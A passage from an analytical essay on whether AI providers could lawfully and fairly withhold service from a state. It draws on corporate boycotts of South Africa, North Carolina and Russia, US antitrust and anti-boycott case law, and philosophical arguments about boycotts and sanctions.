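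Some companies officially left but kept supplying the market. IBM sold its subsidiary to a new company set up for its local employees, and the new company signed contracts to keep importing IBM products. Time's *Life After the Americans Leave* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement assuring customers that the full range would still be available. General Motors and Coca-Cola kept similar supply deals. Multinational Monitor (1987) found that only Kodak, of the four best-known firms to announce their departure that autumn, meant to end all trade.

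Kodak forbade its subsidiaries worldwide to supply South Africa after 30 April 1987. A spokesman said the delay gave customers, such as hospitals that needed X-ray film, time to find other suppliers (Los Angeles Times, *Kodak to Leave S. Africa, Stop Selling Products There*). Most of the employees who stood to lose their jobs were Black, mixed-race or Asian. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported that, despite the ban, Kodak film from factories outside the United States was still widely on sale in South Africa. It reported the same of IBM's computers.

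### Did leaving South Africa matter?

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of the boycott of South Africa is Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*. If investors expected the boycott to hurt, prices should have fallen on announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and companies' departures. The authors found that these announcements had little discernible effect on the value of the American banks and companies involved, or on South Africa's financial markets. Their main explanation was that the companies had very little at stake in South Africa.

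They also suggested that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries" (quoted in Nairobi Law Monthly, *Does divestment work*). Much of the campaign consisted of divestment, in which universities and pension funds sold their shares in companies that operated in South Africa, usually to buyers who cared less about apartheid. Welch still held this view in 2014, when he advised activists to look for other methods (Liu, 2014, *Professor gives lecture on limited fiscal impact of divestment*).

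The usual reply is that share prices were the wrong thing to measure. *Foreign companies continue to prop up the Kremlin*, an article by political scientists in Good Authority, argues that the campaigns attached a stigma to doing business in South Africa and that global pressure helped to bring the regime down. A stigma could well have isolated white South Africans without moving a share price. But stigma is much harder to measure, and it operated alongside a sports boycott, an arms embargo, years of revolt in the Black townships and the end of the Cold War. President F. W. de Klerk began dismantling apartheid in 1990, and it is hard to say how much companies contributed to that decision.

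One commercial refusal clearly hurt South Africa. In the summer of 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Within weeks the government had closed the stock exchange and frozen repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. Although South Africa could buy film elsewhere, it could not easily find other lenders during a panic. Chase seems to have worried mainly about getting its money back, though it was also under pressure from campaigners.

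### North Carolina's bathroom law

North Carolina passed House Bill 2 (HB2) on 23 March 2016. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), the law stopped cities from passing their own protections for gay and transgender people and required transgender people in government buildings to use the bathroom matching the sex on their birth certificate.

Within two weeks PayPal had cancelled an operations centre in Charlotte that would have employed 400 people. Deutsche Bank froze an expansion, and several musicians called off concerts. The NBA moved its 2017 All-Star Game from Charlotte to New Orleans, and the NCAA, which runs college sports, moved championship games out of the state. Supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment had used the same tactic in the 1970s, keeping conventions out of states that had not ratified it.

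In March 2017 two Associated Press reporters estimated that the law would cost the state more than $3.76 billion in lost business over 12 years (Dalesio and Drew, 2017, *'Bathroom bill' to cost North Carolina $3.76 billion*). PayPal's centre accounted for $2.66 billion of this. The reporters took that figure from the state's forecast that the centre would add more than $200 million a year to the economy (infonews.ca, *How AP tallied the cost of North Carolina's "bathroom bill"*).

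Hall (2017), in *The Truth About the Economic Impact of North Carolina's 'Bathroom Bill'*, an article on a conservative news site, objected that one 400-job project made up most of the Associated Press's total. The objection is fair. The state's forecast for the project works out at more than $500,000 a year per job, which only makes sense if the state was counting a lot of knock-on business, and officials courting an employer have reason to be optimistic. The Associated Press, however, thought its total was probably too low, because it could count only the losses it had found.

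Either way, the loss was small relative to the state's economy. Spread over 12 years, $3.76 billion is about $310 million a year, or roughly 0.06% of an economy that Smart Meetings, an events trade magazine, put at more than $500 billion. The magazine also noted that few large companies already operating in North Carolina had publicly penalized the state financially.

Even so, the legislature passed a compromise over HB2 on 30 March 2017, days after the Associated Press published its estimate. Pat McCrory, the governor who signed the law, had narrowly lost re-election in November 2016 although Donald Trump carried the state, and a deal to repeal the law had collapsed in December. By late March the NCAA was about to choose championship hosts up to 2022 and had warned that North Carolina would get none unless the law changed.

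The compromise removed the rule about birth certificates. It also left the regulation of bathrooms to the legislature and banned new local anti-discrimination ordinances covering private businesses until December 2020. Gay and transgender rights groups called it a betrayal. The NCAA accepted it reluctantly, and the NBA gave Charlotte the 2019 All-Star Game.

A loss of 0.06% is very unlikely to have frightened the legislators by itself. But the cancellations were unusually easy to notice, because they continued for a year and reached college basketball, which many North Carolinians care about a great deal. Meta's block on news in Canada did far more damage to news outlets, but most Canadians surveyed did not know about it.

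The boycotters also kept serving ordinary customers. PayPal refused to build an office in Charlotte, but people there could still use PayPal. The NBA moved one game, which North Carolinians could still watch. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be cancelling a data centre or a new office, not cutting off everyone's access to its chatbot.

### California's travel ban

HB2 also led California to pass a 2016 law barring state agencies from paying for non-essential travel to states that had passed laws discriminating against gay or transgender people since June 2015. This was a government boycott, but it shows what can happen when a boycott has no planned end. *California lawmakers overturn travel ban to states with anti-LGBTQ+ laws*, in the San Francisco student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress, reports that the list grew from four states to more than 20. UCSF's notice to staff, *End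 of State-Funded Travel Ban*, puts the final number at 24. North Carolina stayed on the list even after its compromise.

California repealed its travel ban in September 2023, by 64 votes to 12 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate. Toni Atkins, the Democratic leader of the Senate and the first openly gay person to hold that post, sponsored the repeal. Her office said the ban had "unintentionally hampered Californians" who wanted to do research and business in the listed states or engage with people there (CalCoastNews' *California lawmakers vote to end ban on travel to anti-LGBTQ states*, 2023). Koseff judged in *End state travel ban* (CalMatters) that the ban had restricted Californians more than the people it aimed to punish. The state replaced it with an advertising campaign to promote acceptance.

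The growth of the list is probably the clearest evidence that California's travel ban did not work, since states kept passing the laws it targeted. Losing a few conference trips put far less pressure on a state than losing an All-Star Game. The demand was also vague, because each state had a different law to repeal, and none of them faced the other pressures that North Carolina did.

### Airbnb in the West Bank

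In November 2018 Airbnb, the home-rental site, announced that it would remove about 200 listings in Israeli settlements in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. It said the settlements were at the core of the dispute between Israelis and Palestinians. It made no demands of the Israeli government and set no conditions for restoring the listings.

Within about a week a legal group organised a suit on behalf of a dozen American Jewish families, and other suits followed. *Airbnb will no longer delist Jewish settlements in the West Bank* (2019), from the property news site The Real Deal, reports that the plaintiffs accused Airbnb of discrimination in courts in Jerusalem, Delaware and California. The company settled all the cases in April 2019. It agreed to allow listings throughout the West Bank and promised to give any profits from them to non-profit organisations. Jewish News'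 *Airbnb to reverse ban on West Bank settlement listings* adds that the company had never taken the listings down.

Airbnb ended up with critics on both sides. Amnesty International (2019) called the reversal "reprehensible and cowardly", and the chief Palestinian negotiator accused the company of complicity. Airbnb insisted that it had never boycotted Israel. The hosts it tried to exclude were few, but some were American citizens who could easily sue in American courts, as could almost anyone an AI provider refused in a US state.

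### The exit from Russia

Researchers at Yale and the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) began tracking companies in Russia within weeks of the invasion. By their account, more than 1,000 multinationals said they would leave (Sonnenfeld, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2023, *The Russian business retreat*). But in July 2026 KSE counted only 565 complete exits (*565 international companies have fully exited Russia*). Another 1,373 companies had suspended business or announced plans to leave, and the other 2,362, or 55% of those it tracks, remained in Russia.

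The 55% figure makes the exodus look smaller than it was, because the database also includes sports associations, film companies and firms that only ever exported to Russia. KSE Institute prefers to count the roughly 1,650 foreign groups that earned revenue through local companies, and about a third of those have left. In 2021, the groups that left employed 622,400 people and earned $115 billion, or 36% of the sample's revenue, according to the institute's *80th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies' exit* (2026). But the split between groups that left and those that stayed has hardly changed since April 2022.

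Most of these businesses carried on under new owners. In a sample of large foreign firms, 183 (62%) had left Russia by the end of 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war*. Russian businesses bought 103 of them and local managers took over 40. These exits resembled IBM's from South Africa, but on a much larger scale and with the Russian state taking a share. Sellers must now accept a discount of at least 60% and then pay an exit tax of 35%, according to Colliander's *Fast i Ryssland* (2026).

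Companies that stay in Russia also risk losing control of their businesses there. Nestlé kept its Russian factories but stopped investing and withdrew brands such as KitKat. In September 2026 Vladimir Putin put the Russian businesses of Nestlé and the French supermarket chain Auchan under temporary management (Meduza, 2026). KSE has documented 32 full or partial seizures and estimates that foreign companies lost more than $170 billion through write-offs, seizures, unfair court rulings and exit taxes.

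KSE also calculated that the firms still in Russia paid at least $20 billion in taxes there in 2024. Some of that money funds the war, which is the strongest economic argument for leaving. But a business sold to a Russian owner keeps paying tax, so the state loses revenue only to the extent that the business shrinks.

Observers disagree about whether the corporate exits helped or hurt Russia. In 2023 the New York Times argued that Putin had turned them into a windfall for the state and its friends. Four of the Yale and KSE researchers answered in Fortune (2023) that the exodus had weakened Russia, and asked why Putin had put all four of them on his sanctions list if it had helped him. Their being sanctioned shows that he resented them, but it doesn't show that the exodus hurt Russia.

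Three years later, Russia's economy is weak but has not collapsed. It grew by 1% in the third quarter of 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Russian economy growth slows to 1 percent in third quarter* (2026) lists Western sanctions and Russia's own measures against foreign firms among the factors holding back investment. ABC News' *Russia's wartime economy faces long-term erosion from debt and military spending* (2026) reports that the government can still pay for the war, helped by high oil prices. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the corporate exits from the effects of sanctions, military spending and lost European gas sales.

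### Technology firms and Russian opinion

Technology companies were among the first to act. Days after the invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Apple to stop supplying Russians and to close the App Store to them, hoping this would move young Russians to oppose the war. Like the hypothetical provider, he reasoned that people who lose a popular service will turn on their government.

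Apple stopped selling its devices in Russia and limited Apple Pay, but left the App Store open. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended new sales, and Netflix shut its service down. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, stayed, arguing that Russians needed more access to the internet because the government was already cutting them off from independent news.

Russians did not respond as Fedorov hoped. In a March 2022 poll, 49% expected the departure of foreign companies to make no difference to their lives and 32% expected to be worse off (Interfax's *Nearly half of Russians expect exodus of foreign companies won't affect quality*, 2022). The government soon legalised imports of foreign goods without the manufacturer's consent, so shops could keep selling iPhones.

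Hammar's *The Invasion of Ukraine Increased Public Support for Putin* finds that support for Putin rose by 13 percentage points after the invasion, based on surveys by Gallup and the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. People often rally to a government at the start of a war, and some Russians may have been afraid to answer honestly, so the rise does not prove that the boycott backfired. But it is hard to believe, given that rise, that losing Netflix turned many people against the war.

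In early 2026, 56% of Russians wanted Western brands to return, and 27% named software makers among those they wanted back (Meduza's *56% of Russians want Western brands to return after war-driven exodus*, 2026). But wanting the brands back doesn't mean blaming the Kremlin for their absence. On 5 December 2026 RBC, a Russian business news outlet, quoted Putin as saying that the people who had pressed companies to leave had expected everything to collapse, and that it hadn't. He is not a neutral judge, but he is right that there was no collapse.

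The exits may have other justifications that don't depend on changing the Russian government's mind. A company that leaves stops paying taxes that help fund an army it objects to, and it may not want its name on goods sold in Russia.

### When boycotts have worked

The North Carolina boycott is the only clear success among these cases, and it was only partial. It differs from the others in four ways that probably helped: the boycotters demanded one specific thing, there were many of them, the legislature could grant the demand without giving up much, and the state could not easily replace what it lost. One success is not enough to show which of these mattered most.

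| Boycott | Specific demand? | Many participants? | Could the target give way? | Hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Broad: end apartheid | Yes | Only by giving up white rule | Loans yes, goods mostly not |
| North Carolina | Repeal HB2 | Yes, in several industries | Yes | Yes, for events and new jobs |
| California's travel ban | Varied among 24 states | A few other governments | Yes, one law at a time | No, the loss was tiny |
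| Airbnb | None | No | Not asked to | No, guests could book elsewhere |
| Russia | Broad: end the war | Yes | Only by abandoning the war | Some technology yes, most goods no |

An AI provider could easily make a specific demand, as the one in the invented case does by seeking the repeal of a named law. It would still have to decide in advance whether a partial repeal was enough, because boycotters responded differently to North Carolina's compromise. The sports leagues came back, while California kept its ban for six more years.

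A state legislature can also repeal a law quickly if it wants to. But HB2's opponents had a governor, a city council and many local businesses on their side, and PayPal had nothing to gain from a change in the bathroom rules. The invented provider has to comply with the law it opposes, so legislators could dismiss its protest as ordinary lobbying, much as Illinois could ignore Ash.

A boycott with many participants would be harder to organize in AI. The companies that boycotted North Carolina came from different industries, so PayPal did not lose business to the NBA when it cancelled its office there. AI providers compete for the same users, and each would gain if a rival withdrew, as Alibaba and Baidu hoped to when OpenAI tightened its block on China. The providers could agree to leave together, but competition law might treat the agreement as a group boycott.

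AI models meet the last condition least well, because a state's residents could open an account with a rival the same day. A provider can cut people off more thoroughly than Kodak could, since no shop can import a hosted model from a third country without the provider's help. Businesses that have built a model into their own software would need longer to switch, and they might complain the most to legislators. But even they found alternatives quickly when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026.

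A state might struggle to replace lost investment. A provider that planned a large data centre or a few hundred jobs there could announce that it would build elsewhere until the law changed, as PayPal did. This would work only where the legislature wanted the project, and some towns would rather not have a data centre.

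## When is a boycott of a jurisdiction itself illegal?

If several AI providers agree to leave a state together so that none of them loses its customers there to the others, American competition law can treat the agreement as a crime.

### Why the agreement matters

The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", such as group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. If three AI providers separately decided to leave Ohio in the same week, there would be no agreement, and each could rely on the freedom to choose customers that the Supreme Court recognised in *Colgate*.

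Conspirators rarely write down their agreement, so courts infer it from conduct. In a 1979 case about a boycott of Missouri, the trial judge thought that an invitation to act, a strong motive for acting together and knowledge that others were doing the same would be enough to infer an agreement. A chief executive who posted that the company would leave Ohio if its rivals did too would publicly provide much of that evidence.

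Courts judge most business agreements by their effects, but they treat some as illegal per se, which means condemning them without asking whether they harmed anyone. In 1959 the Supreme Court let Klor's, a small appliance shop in San Francisco, sue a neighbouring department store that had allegedly persuaded manufacturers not to supply it. The Court said it was no defence that shoppers could buy a fridge from hundreds of other stores. By the same reasoning, AI providers that agreed to leave Ohio together could not defend themselves simply by pointing out that Ohioans still had other chatbots. Since 1985, though, courts have often asked whether the boycotters had market power before treating a boycott as illegal per se.

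### Missouri and the Equal Rights Amendment

The closest American precedent for refusing to do business with a state over its politics is the National Organization for Women's (NOW) 1970s boycott of conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between the sexes into the Constitution. Missouri's attorney general, John Ashcroft, sued NOW in 1978. He also encouraged other boycotted states to sue, according to the National Archives' DocsTeach page *Guidelines for Action for the NOW Economic Boycott Campaign*.

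In *State of Missouri v. National Organization for Women Inc* (1980), the Eighth Circuit ruled two to one against Missouri, which had sued over NOW's boycott of states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Nobody disputed that motels and restaurants had lost money, or that NOW intended this so that their owners would press legislators to ratify. Judge Stephenson nevertheless concluded that Congress had written the Sherman Act to regulate business competitors. During debate on the bill, one senator warned that it would apply to Southern farmers who had agreed not to buy from a trust that sold jute bagging. John Sherman, the sponsor, called this "a very extraordinary proposition".

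Stephenson also relied on *Noerr*, a 1961 case in which railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to attempts to influence legislation, even if they harmed rivals. Stephenson saw NOW's boycott as another way to influence legislation. He also rejected Missouri's claim that NOW had wrongfully interfered with local businesses, because the First Amendment right to petition the government outweighed it.

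Judge Gibson, dissenting, agreed with Missouri that the cases differed because the railroads had combined to get laws that would harm others, while NOW had combined to harm others to get a law. This is a strong objection, and the Supreme Court later used much the same distinction against a different boycott. But the Court declined to review Missouri's case, so the decision is still precedent in the seven states of the Eighth Circuit.

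### The merchants of Port Gibson

In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, gave local officials a list of demands that included desegregated schools and Black police officers. When they got no satisfactory answer, several hundred people met at a church and voted to stop buying from white merchants. The merchants sued three years later. A Mississippi judge held 130 defendants, including the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, liable for about $1.25 million, mostly for seven years of lost earnings.

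The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that states have broad power to regulate economic activity but no comparable right to prohibit peaceful political activity like this boycott. Some boycotters had used violence or threats, and merchants could recover only the losses these caused.

As in Missouri, the people who lost money were not the officials who could meet most of the demands. But Stevens stressed that the boycotters were not trying to destroy legitimate competition and were seeking rights the Constitution already promised them. It is unclear how far the ruling protects a boycott for a less fundamental cause, or a boycott by sellers instead of customers.

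### The lawyers who stopped taking cases

In 1983 about 100 private lawyers handled most of the cases in which Washington, D.C., paid for a poor defendant's lawyer. They earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. After the mayor told them there was no money for a rise, they agreed to take no new cases from 6 September. About 90% of them took part, and within ten days senior figures in the courts thought the system was close to collapse. The city raised the rate to $35 an hour, and the lawyers began taking new cases again.

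The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought an antitrust case against the lawyers' association and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Justice Stevens, who had also written the *Claiborne* opinion, accepted that the old fees might have been too low and that defendants might now get better lawyers. The boycott was still illegal per se, because competitors had agreed to withhold their services until they got a higher price.

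The lawyers argued that, like the railroads in *Noerr*, they had only been trying to change a law. Stevens answered that the railroads' campaign would have restrained trade only if the legislature had passed the laws they wanted, whereas the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get the law passed. He said the Port Gibson boycott was different because the boycotters had sought no special advantage for themselves.

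An appeals court wanted special care taken with boycotts that carry a message. Justice Stevens replied that every boycott carries the message that "we will not do business until you do what we ask".

### Several AI providers against one state

Suppose three large AI providers jointly announce that they will block a state's residents from their chatbots until the legislature repeals a law requiring expensive safety audits.

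| | Did the boycotters compete with each other? | What did they stand to gain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, 1970s | Not in any market the boycott affected | A constitutional amendment, no profit | Lawful |
| Port Gibson, 1966 | No, they were customers | Equal treatment | Peaceful parts protected |
| Washington lawyers, 1983 | Yes | Higher fees | Illegal per se |
| Joint AI boycott | Yes | Lower costs | Probably illegal |

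The providers most resemble the lawyers, because they would be competitors withholding what they sell, and repeal would save them money. In 1988 the Supreme Court warned that a loose reading of *Noerr* would let firms excuse an agreed cut in output as a way to "dramatize the plight of their industry and spur legislative action". Stevens quoted that warning in 1990. A joint announcement by providers, meant to show legislators the harm their law had done, would closely fit the conduct it describes.

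The providers could reply that they would be asking a legislature to change a general law, as NOW did, whereas the lawyers were demanding a higher price from their customer, the city. The majority in Missouri v. NOW wrote that its decision rested on the right to petition, not on NOW's lack of a commercial motive. But that ruling came from a lower court, ten years before the Supreme Court ruled on the lawyers' boycott, and NOW did not compete for any of the business that moved.

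A sincere objection to the law would probably not protect the providers either. Stevens assumed that the lawyers might have had altruistic motives, but he still judged their boycott by its immediate objective, which was higher pay. The result is harder to predict if the providers would gain nothing financially from repeal, as when they leave together over an abortion law. They would still be rivals who had agreed to withhold a service, but no court appears to have decided such a case.

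A coalition drawn from different industries, like the one against North Carolina's bathroom law, would be safer. The AI providers could also lobby together, since Stevens called the lawyers' publicity and lobbying fully protected. They could sign a joint letter against the law and pay for a joint advertising campaign, but each would have to decide on its own whether to leave.

If a boycott violates the Sherman Act, companies can be fined up to $100 million, individuals can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and victims can sue for three times their losses.

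### X and the advertisers

Two recent disputes over advertising show how courts and regulators treat refusals to do business that have a political element. In 2024 X, Elon Musk's social network, sued the World Federation of Advertisers and companies including Mars and CVS, alleging that they had agreed through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. The alliance dealt with "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from content that might embarrass the advertiser.

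Judge Jane Boyle in Dallas dismissed X Corp's suit against advertisers on 26 March 2026, as Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reports. She found that X had not alleged harm to competition, or a loss of the kind competition law is meant to remedy. She considered, among other things, whether the alleged plan had helped rival social networks, according to MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026).

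X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that a boycott need not involve the victim's competitors. When members of a trade association jointly press a trading partner for better terms, the partner suffers directly, as Washington did in 1983. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, took no position on whether the suit should survive. It argued that Boyle had confused whether competition suffered with whether X's own loss flowed from that, and that X had adequately alleged the loss.

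If several AI providers jointly cut off a jurisdiction's residents, those residents would probably have a stronger case than X. As consumers, they would lose a choice between rival sellers, so a court could readily see how the boycott had reduced competition.

### The FTC's advertising orders

The FTC has gone further than the courts. When the advertising group Omnicom wanted to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion, the FTC alleged that agencies had coordinated decisions not to advertise on certain sites. Its final order, announced in September 2025, bars Omnicom from denying advertising money to publishers over their political views unless an individual client expressly asks for it (FTC, 2025). The order also covers Omnicom turning away advertisers on the grounds it lists.

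Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, criticized the June 2025 draft in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*. It objected that private firms may lawfully refuse customers when they act independently, and it found little concrete evidence that the agencies had coordinated. The first objection is correct as general law, but Omnicom accepted the restriction to complete its merger.

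In April 2026 the FTC and eight states, including Texas and Florida, sued three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. They alleged that the agencies had agreed since 2018 on a common minimum standard that cut off sites accused of "misinformation". All three settled, as did Havas, the last of the six largest agencies. A federal court approved the settlements, so the FTC did not have to prove its theory at trial.

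The FTC was less successful against Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, which fought the agency's demand for documents in court. A trial judge blocked the demand as a probable First Amendment violation, and an appeals court kept the block in place by two votes to one in October 2025 (MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*). The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that the FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026, saying that the settlement with the three agencies had resolved the matter.

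An AI provider that decided on its own to refuse service to a state would not break the rule these orders enforce, but it would give the FTC a reason to look through its messages to rivals. If it later needed approval for an acquisition, the FTC could ask it to promise, as Omnicom did, not to turn customers away over politics.

### Boycotts at a foreign government's request

Some American laws restrict boycotts by a single firm. In the 1970s Arab League countries pressed foreign companies to boycott Israel, and Congress responded with rules that are now part 760 of the Export Administration Regulations. These bar US companies, and foreign subsidiaries they control, from helping to enforce one foreign country's boycott of another that is friendly to the United States, unless American law supports the boycott. Companies must also generally report requests to take part.

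The ban on refusing business applies only when the boycotting country has required or requested the refusal, or the company has agreed to it. If a Gulf government told a US provider to drop its Israeli users in return for a licence, the provider would break the rules by obeying. This ban would not apply if the provider dropped them because its executives objected to Israel's conduct in Gaza. Nor would it apply to the boycott of Ohio, because no foreign government would be involved.

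### States that refuse to hire boycotters

Most US states have their own measures against boycotts of Israel, usually as conditions on public contracts. Texas, for example, requires companies with at least ten employees to certify that they do not boycott Israel to receive public contracts worth $100,000 or more. It passed a similar law on boycotts of fossil fuel companies in 2021. The Israel law exempts decisions made for ordinary business purposes, so a provider that left Israel because of high costs could keep its Texas contracts, but one that left in protest could not.

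Legislatures could adapt these laws to protect American states. If a dozen politically friendly states joined Ohio in refusing to buy from any firm that boycotted it, the boycott would cost the firm far more.

In 2018, the *Arkansas Times*, a Little Rock newspaper, challenged Arkansas's law on boycotts of Israel. To keep selling advertisements to a public college, the paper had to either certify that it was not boycotting Israel or cut its prices by 20%. It had never boycotted Israel, but its publisher objected to signing a political pledge.

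In *Arkansas Times v. Waldrip* (2022), the full Eighth Circuit upheld the law. It read the law as covering only commercial decisions, which left the newspaper free to criticise Israel and the law itself. The judges held that refusing to buy something is not speech, because observers cannot tell why a firm has not bought a product unless it explains. They read *Claiborne* as protecting the speeches, meetings and picketing around the boycott, but not the refusal to buy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

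This reading of *Claiborne* is hard to reconcile with the case's result. Port Gibson's merchants lost money mostly because people stopped shopping at their stores, and the Supreme Court would not let them recover losses from peaceful boycotting. Federal judges in Kansas, Arizona and Texas had read the case more broadly when they blocked similar laws in 2018 and 2019, but those states narrowed their laws before an appeals court could resolve the question.

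### Is refusing AI service a form of speech?

If a state passed a law requiring chatbot providers to serve its residents, a boycotting provider would have to argue that its refusal was protected expression. *Waldrip* is a bad precedent for that argument. An observer cannot tell whether an account was blocked because of politics, sanctions or a software fault, so the provider's message would come from its announcement of the block. A state could forbid the block and still let the provider publish any criticism it wanted.

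A political motive does not protect every refusal either. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a dockworkers' union had broken labour law by refusing to unload cargo from the Soviet Union in protest at its invasion of Afghanistan.

The provider's strongest precedent would be *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a website designer in Colorado, wanted to make wedding sites but not for same-sex couples, a refusal the state's public accommodation law would have forbidden. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Colorado could not force her to create expressive work carrying a message she disagreed with. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the law regulated the conduct of a business that had chosen to serve the public.

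A chatbot also writes on request, so a provider could argue that Ohio was forcing it to write for people against its will. But Smith and Colorado had agreed, before any ruling, that her designs were expressive and that she would serve gay customers who wanted other work. She objected to the message. The provider, by contrast, would refuse every Ohioan, including one who wanted a recipe or a letter urging repeal of the law the provider opposed.

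It would also have to show that a chatbot's answers are its own speech, which courts have not settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech.

A provider's position would be much closer to Smith's if it kept serving Ohio but set its chatbot to decline all users' requests, wherever they live, for arguments in favour of the Ohio law. The provider would then be refusing to express a particular view, and it would put almost no economic pressure on the legislature.

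## Is it fair to refuse people because of what their government does?

An AI provider that blocks a state's residents to influence the people who passed a law hurts residents who did not pass it. Philosophers have discussed this kind of pressure mostly when writing about consumer boycotts and economic sanctions. Their arguments also apply to AI providers, but they need some adjustment for the size of the firms and how much people rely on their models.

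### Reasons to refuse

The philosopher Linda Radzik argued in 2017 that the case for a boycott depends partly on whether the boycotters are trying to avoid taking part in a wrong or to punish the wrongdoer. People who only want to avoid taking part don't need the boycott to succeed, but people who want to punish have to target the right people.

Polaroid had a strong reason not to supply the South African government, which used its products to make passbook photographs. An AI firm would be in much the same position if a secret police force used its model to sort protesters' messages, and it should cut off the police. It would have far less reason to cut off a teacher in the same country who uses the model to plan lessons, and whose only link to the abuse may be paying tax. B4Ukraine's *The Business of Leaving*, a campaign report that urges companies to leave Russia, cites the UN human rights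 office's view that paying tax to a government does not by itself involve a business in that government's abuses. If that is right, selling to someone who pays tax would hardly involve a business in them either.

Firms may also refuse service to deny resources to a harmful government. Armstrong's *Dealing with Dictators* describes scholars who argue that trade with dictatorships entrenches their rulers and can even help new dictators emerge. This is most plausible for goods like oil, which a ruler can sell for cash, whereas AI subscriptions send money out of the country. A government could use a model for propaganda or hacking, but a provider can withhold that help by refusing to serve ministries, armies and their suppliers. Wider use might raise productivity and therefore tax revenue, but so might most useful imports, including medicine.

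Finally, a provider could claim that it is free to refuse customers. Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser, in *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, start from the common view that no company has a right to a customer's business, so a customer who leaves does it no wrong. A provider could argue in the same way that nobody has a right to its chatbot.

The freedom to boycott is weaker when a boycott forces people who disagree with it to take part. *Dissidents and Innocents* treats simple boycotts as an exercise of ordinary freedoms such as association, but holds boycotts that coerce dissenting members of the boycotting group to a higher standard. An AI provider's boycott would coerce dissenters on a large scale. Under terms like OpenAI's, the developer in Berlin whose travel app runs on the model would have to refuse the same people as the provider or risk losing the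 account. The provider's employees would have to carry out the block, and executives can usually order it without asking them.

### Punishing people for a law they may oppose

Lechterman and colleagues accept that boycotters may choose a target because it commits an injustice, supports those who do, benefits from it, or could stop it. Residents of a democracy come closest to being able to stop it, since voters can replace a legislature.

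Suppose an AI provider blocks a state because of a law its government passed. The state has 2.3 million adults, of whom 2.2 million can vote. If 60% of eligible voters turn out and 55% of them choose the party that later passes the law, it receives about 726,000 votes. That is less than a third of the adults the block would affect, and some of those voters will have chosen the party for unrelated reasons.

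The debate about economic sanctions has dealt with this problem at far higher stakes. The UN Security Council used sanctions only twice between 1945 and 1990, then sanctioned eleven countries within a few years. Gordon's *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine*, written after that increase, compares sanctions to a siege, in which an army deliberately uses civilians' hunger to put pressure on their rulers. Gordon's 1999 essay *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* adds that sanctions harm the most vulnerable and least political people in a country.

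George Lopez replied in *More Ethical than Not* (1999) that the failures came from unimaginative design and poor execution, and that sanctions were becoming more precise. *The Morality of Sanctions* (Pattison, 2015) also defends sanctions, arguing that they do not necessarily have the faults critics allege, such as using the suffering of innocent people to change policy.

Losing a chatbot does far less harm than losing food or medicine, so Gordon's objection is much weaker against an AI boycott. Gordon's point about method still applies, because the invented provider's plan works only if residents miss the chatbot enough to complain. An alternative based on Lopez's reply is to refuse only the legislature and the state's agencies. That would be fairer, although legislators could ignore it more easily than complaints from millions of voters.

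Refusal can also hurt the government's opponents most. *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions*, an essay on research into sanctions, concludes that they disproportionately hurt opposition groups and marginalised people, while elites and their supporters escape most of the harm. Sanctions may also give governments a reason to become more repressive.

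The essay is about whole economies, but a similar problem arises with AI. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so blocking a Chinese dissident from a foreign model helps the censors by leaving that person with models the government supervises. This argument is weak for a US state, whose residents could open an account with another American provider.

### Does a boycott bypass democracy?

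The philosopher Waheed Hussain argued in 2012 that consumers who use their buying power to change society are doing something like making law, and so owe their fellow citizens something like a democratic process. He compared unrestricted boycotting to a rich person bribing officials to spend more on health care for the poor, which is wrong even if the result is good.

Matsuo (2023), in *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?*, a Japanese article on this debate, sets out the five values that Hussain thought were at risk. Boycotters could in effect deprive minorities of basic liberties. Richer groups would have more say than poorer ones. Bargaining would replace argument, people would have to follow rules that no legislature would adopt, and political conflict would spread into everyday life. Hussain illustrated the danger of unequal say with Mexico, which voted in 1975 for a UN resolution that called Zionism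 a form of racism. American Jews responded with a large tourism boycott, which Palestinians, with much less money to spend, could hardly have matched.

Hussain did not reject all such pressure. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote his six conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The pressure takes away nobody's basic liberties.
2. It makes real progress on an agenda that rests on a reasonable idea of the common good.
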